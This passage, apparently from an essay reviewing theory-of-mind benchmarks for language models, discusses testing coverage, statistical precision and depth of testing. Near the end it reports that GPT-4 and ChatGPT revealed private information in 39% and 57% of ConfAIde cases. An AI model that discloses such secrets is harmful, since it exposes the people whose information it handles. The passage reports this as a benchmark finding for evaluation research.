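The scheme also carries over an assumption of consistency from research on people. Riemer and colleagues argue that we expect a person to reason consistently across different questions about the same situation, and that current language models don't. If a five-year-old understands one story about a hidden feeling, a psychologist can expect her to understand a similar one. But a model's good score on one ability may not predict its score on a closely related one, as the yummy-yucky results suggest. A few items per category are therefore less informative about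 a model than about a child.

### Whether every combination needs a test

To leave no gaps, benchmarks would have to cover 126 combinations of the seven categories, six forms of input (text, cartoon, image, grid, 3D simulation and video) and three kinds of role (watching, acting with a partner that doesn't reason about the system, and acting with one that does). Using the 39 abilities in ATOMS instead of the seven categories would raise the number to 702.

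Many of these would measure nothing useful. Irony between coloured squares in a wordless grid is hard to define, and no product depends on it. A text-only service for booking train tickets has to detect that a customer doesn't know about a cancellation, but it will never have to work out what she can see. A robot that hands tools to a mechanic needs to track what he can see more than what he knows. For the robot's makers, a good test of visual perspective in a real workshop would be more useful than good scores in the other six categories.

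Broad coverage also reduces precision when the number of items is limited. A model that gets 80% on 21 stories could easily have a true accuracy 17 points higher or lower. With 200 stories, the margin is under six points. A benchmark that spreads a few hundred stories over many abilities can show that a model does badly on one of them, but it can't rank two good models on any single ability.

On the other hand, companies sell the same general-purpose model for thousands of uses and can't list in advance which mental states those uses will involve. The abilities also depend on one another. A model that can't tell which apples the grandfather sees will also get his belief wrong, and a benchmark that tests only belief won't show why. Models' low scores on CogToM's unfamiliar tasks are another reason not to assume that they perform well on abilities that haven't been tested.

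A reasonable compromise is to test general-purpose models broadly but shallowly, and to test in depth wherever a mistake would do harm. ConfAIde, one of the benchmarks that Sarıtaş and colleagues added, is an example of in-depth testing. In its hardest tasks, a model summarizes a discussion that contains private information, and the summary will go to everyone at the meeting. To do this well, the model has to keep track of who already knows the secret and who would mind if it got out. GPT-4 and ChatGPT revealed private information in 39% and 57% of cases, respectively, where people would normally keep quiet. The survey's table lists ConfAIde under belief, intention and knowledge but not emotion, although minding that a secret got out is an emotional reaction.

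Of the 42 benchmarks, only a bargaining game tests desire or emotion in a live exchange. The most useful missing tests are probably ones where the system talks to someone whose feelings or wishes matter and whose reactions depend on what it says, since more than a billion people now use AI, many of them for advice.
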